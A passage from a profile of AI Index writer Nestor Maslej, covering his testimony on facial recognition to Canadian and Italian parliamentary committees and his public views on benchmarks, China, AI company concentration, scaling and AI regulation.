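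Maslej had a more prominent role in the second full edition, published in February 2026, as one of its four core writers. Core writers draft text for the report, which more than 100 experts helped to produce. The findings in both publications belong to the whole writing team and are not his personal conclusions.

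## What has he argued in public, and what policy roles has he held?

Maslej has testified about AI to parliamentary committees in Canada and Italy. His biographies also list a fellowship at CIGI, membership in an OECD expert group and briefings for American policymakers. As a witness he mostly presented data and avoided recommending particular laws. He gave his opinions more freely in the Policy Prompt interview of 31 January 2025. Most of his views on record come from that interview, and he may have changed his mind since.

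### Testimony in Canada

On 9 June 2022, while still a research associate, Maslej appeared by video before Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, which was studying facial recognition (*Evidence*, 2022). He told members that he was using AI Index data but speaking as a private citizen, and that his views were not Stanford's.

His opening statement covered how well facial recognition worked and who used it. He cited tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency, in which some of the best algorithms in 2017 had error rates of 20% to 50% on certain sets of photographs. By 2021, none of the leading ones was above 3%, and the best had an error rate of 0.1%. He also reported that 18 of 24 American government agencies had facial recognition in 2021, and that six used it to find leads in criminal investigations.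 Investors had put $7.5 billion into facial recognition start-ups since 2017, but only $1.6 million of it into Canadian ones.

Maslej gave some context for the 0.1% figure when members questioned him. It came from a test that used visa photographs to check whether a face matches one known person. On "wild" photographs, where the face may be in shadow or turned away from the camera, the best algorithms got 970 faces in 1,000 right, an error rate thirty times as high. He argued that anyone who justifies a system by its laboratory results should be open about how laboratory conditions differ from those in which they use the system.

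Police often use the technology for a harder task, searching for a face among many. Even a low error rate can then produce mostly false alarms. Suppose cameras scan 10,000 people, ten of whom are wanted, and the system recognises all ten but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It gives about 100 false alerts and ten correct ones, so 91% of its alerts are wrong. The other witness that day, Sharon Polsky of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, recalled a Welsh police force reporting about 92% false positives in 2017. Her figure and Maslej's measure different things, so they need not conflict.

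According to one member, almost every witness in the study had called for a moratorium on police use of facial recognition. Polsky supported one for private companies as well. Maslej declined to take a position, telling Matthew Green, a New Democrat, that the question was outside his expertise and that he would defer to Polsky. He declined again when Greg Fergus, a Liberal, asked whether the Index's own evidence pointed to a moratorium.

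He was less guarded about whether governments knew enough to act. He said there would never be data to answer every question, but "an absence of absolute data does not mean that we shouldn't take action". He gave bias in facial recognition as an example of a well-established problem that regulators could address. Speaking explicitly as an individual, he also said that AI systems' need for data was no reason to leave its collection unregulated. He mentioned that governments could require companies to filter the data used to train language models, but warned that this might make the models perform less well.

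His caution was reasonable for someone who had been in the job about a year and had no background in policing or law. His answer about conflicts of interest was weaker. Green asked whether AI companies funded HAI and whether there were any potential conflicts to put on the record. Maslej replied that he wasn't familiar with the institute's finances. He could have added that people from Google and Anthropic sat on the Index's steering committee.

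The committee published its report, *Facial Recognition Technology and the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence*, in October 2022. It quoted Maslej's error rates as evidence of progress, though the passage leaves out his comparison with photographs taken in poor conditions. The report also included an argument from Brenda McPhail of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, who had told members that facial recognition might become more dangerous as it became more accurate, because police already watch some groups more closely than others and could then target those groups more precisely. If she is right, Maslej's figures address only one objection to the technology, that it makes mistakes.

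### Testimony in Italy

Maslej testified in Italy on 15 June 2023, before the committee that oversees research and documentation services in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of parliament. The committee wanted to know how AI could support parliament's own work, and the hearing was not about a proposed law. The Chamber's *Using Artificial Intelligence to support parliamentary work* (2024) summarizes his evidence in one page. The summary is in the committee's words, which may not match what he said.

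Most of the summary repeats findings from the 2023 AI Index. It also includes a figure for Italians, 50% of whom saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI, which put them between the Chinese and the Americans. As an example of bias, he said the image generator Midjourney had produced four elderly white men when asked for pictures of influential people.

He went beyond the data in a few places, warning that the rising cost of training could concentrate AI development in a few companies and calling for critical thinking from businesses and governments. But the summary contains nothing from him on how a parliament should use AI, which was the committee's main question. Members got more practical suggestions from companies that sell AI products. For example, OpenAI's head of public policy proposed using its models to check whether parliament had already passed similar legislation.

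### Roles known only from biographies

The OECD's page, *Nestor Maslej*, lists him as a member of the Expert Group on OECD AI Index, which is separate from Stanford's AI Index. The page doesn't give when he joined or describe his work for the group. It still has his old job title, so his membership may have ended too.

The same page describes him as a CIGI fellow who writes opinion pieces on AI, and Rise of AI's *Nestor Maslej* adds that he does so regularly. Neither biography gives the title or subject of an article, or the dates of the fellowship. Both say he has briefed "high-level US policymakers", but don't name them or say what the briefings covered. Maslej's own account of the briefings he offered before and after ChatGPT makes this believable, but there is no sign that he held an advisory post.

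### Data and benchmarks

Maslej argues that AI policy needs data because people otherwise react to stories. On Policy Prompt, he gave the example of that week's fall in share prices, which came after the Chinese company DeepSeek's cheap and capable models alarmed investors. He had been reading DeepSeek's paper the week before and thought the result impressive, but had not expected a sell-off. He thought the result continued two trends already visible in the data, more efficient algorithms and newcomers catching up with established companies.

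He admitted that the data has gaps. The Index's sources cover the United States much better than Russia or North Korea, and counts of AI models rely partly on media reports, which can miss work done outside the West.

Maslej criticized benchmarks, although his own report included many of them. He said they had been useful when researchers needed to know whether a system could tell a cat from a dog, but that companies now used small gains on them to promote their models. A high score on school mathematics, he argued, means little to a business that doesn't do that kind of work. He also said that much of what people do at work, such as negotiating or judging when to send an email, is hard to test, as are physical tasks such as construction or cracking an egg.

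This is a good argument against relying on a few academic tests, but it is less convincing against benchmarks in general, because researchers can build them from real work. SWE-bench, which the Index had covered since 2024, uses problems from actual software projects. The human votes that Maslej mentioned as another approach don't solve the problem either, since people may prefer a well-written answer to a correct one.

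He also said that the best systems could probably beat most, if not all, people at competition mathematics, and the 2026 AI Index supports this claim.

Maslej thought the more important question was whether businesses would learn to use AI well. He compared AI to electricity, which factories could not fully exploit until they had redesigned production around it, and said that new technologies typically take 10 to 20 years to raise productivity widely. The 2026 edition's figures show wide adoption but little use of agents. This is compatible with his view, but the figures don't measure how much more productive the organisations became.

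His firmest advice was that organisations should adopt AI now on their own terms, or they would have to adopt it in ten years on much worse terms. He offered no evidence for that prediction. In the same interview, he said that the cost of using AI was falling very fast and that businesses had not yet worked out how to use it reliably. Both are reasons some businesses might do better to wait.

### China and the large AI companies

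Maslej thought the leading American companies had less of an advantage than people assumed. Besides DeepSeek, he pointed to Elon Musk's xAI, which had almost matched OpenAI and Anthropic on benchmarks after about a year. His view has held up well on China, since the gap was still small in the 2026 AI Index.

Maslej doubted that quality alone would decide which models businesses chose. DeepSeek's model avoided questions about the history of the Chinese Communist Party, and he thought this could put companies off. Such avoidance is a serious problem for a public chatbot, but probably a smaller one for a company that wants help with programming. DeepSeek's models are also open, so companies can run and modify them on their own computers, which Maslej described later in the interview as an advantage of open models.

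He said a consensus had formed that countries were in something of an AI race, and he traced that consensus back at least to the American CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidised domestic chip production. He said the threat of sudden tariffs was making countries keener to build up their own AI than to cooperate, but didn't say whether he approved of this change. Canada had published the first national AI strategy in 2017 but was slipping in Stanford's rankings, which he attributed to other countries speeding up. He also said that buying more chips would not be enough to make a country a leader.

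Maslej had warned the Italian committee about concentration in 2023. He returned to the subject in 2025 with a different concern, wondering whether innovation would slow now that OpenAI and Google kept their methods secret. Important advances such as AlexNet (the University of Toronto's 2012 image-recognition system) and the transformer (the design behind today's language models) had spread because researchers published them. DeepSeek is a counterexample, since it had published the paper he was reading.

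His worry that only rich companies can afford the best models is in some tension with his belief that newcomers catch up quickly. He reconciled the two by separating the most advanced models, which were getting more expensive to train, from good but less advanced ones, which were getting cheaper. That distinction fits DeepSeek better than xAI, which caught up by spending heavily. A company can easily lose its lead even if very few others can afford to compete for it.

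Maslej did not take a side on whether larger models would keep getting better. He compared AI with airliners, whose speed rose for decades until the 1970s. He also suspected that there was a better way to build AI, because the human brain needs far less data and energy. But he said that progress over the previous five or six years had come mostly from scaling, with improvements in design only "around the edges". This understated the importance of training in step-by-step reasoning, which gave DeepSeek's R1, released that month, much of its ability. The International AI Safety Report's First Key Update, which he helped to write, later attributed much of the recent progress to such training.

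### Risk and regulation

In the 2025 interview, Maslej said that the 2023 calls for a six-month moratorium on AI research had probably come too soon, and that some signatories, whom he didn't name, now thought so too. The best-known call, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, was narrower than he suggested. It asked companies to pause only the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4.

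His main reason was that people are bad at predicting where technology will go, so they should make their best guess and adjust it as events unfold. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't show that the signatories were wrong. They wanted time to prepare for stronger systems, and the absence of a disaster by early 2025 is weak evidence about whether that preparation was needed. On biological weapons, at least, the First Key Update's findings make the early warnings look less hasty.

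Maslej also mentioned SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. The state's governor had vetoed it in September 2024. Maslej said such laws could have very large consequences for businesses, so lawmakers should base them on facts, not the kind of claims people make on social media. He did not say whether he had supported the bill.

In both his Canadian testimony and the 2025 interview, Maslej argued that AI will become part of people's lives whether they like it or not, and concluded that people should help decide how society uses it. This leaves out the possibility of refusing some uses altogether. Kristen Thomasen, a law professor at the University of British Columbia, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics that facial recognition was not inevitable. By then, several American cities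 had banned or suspended police use of it.
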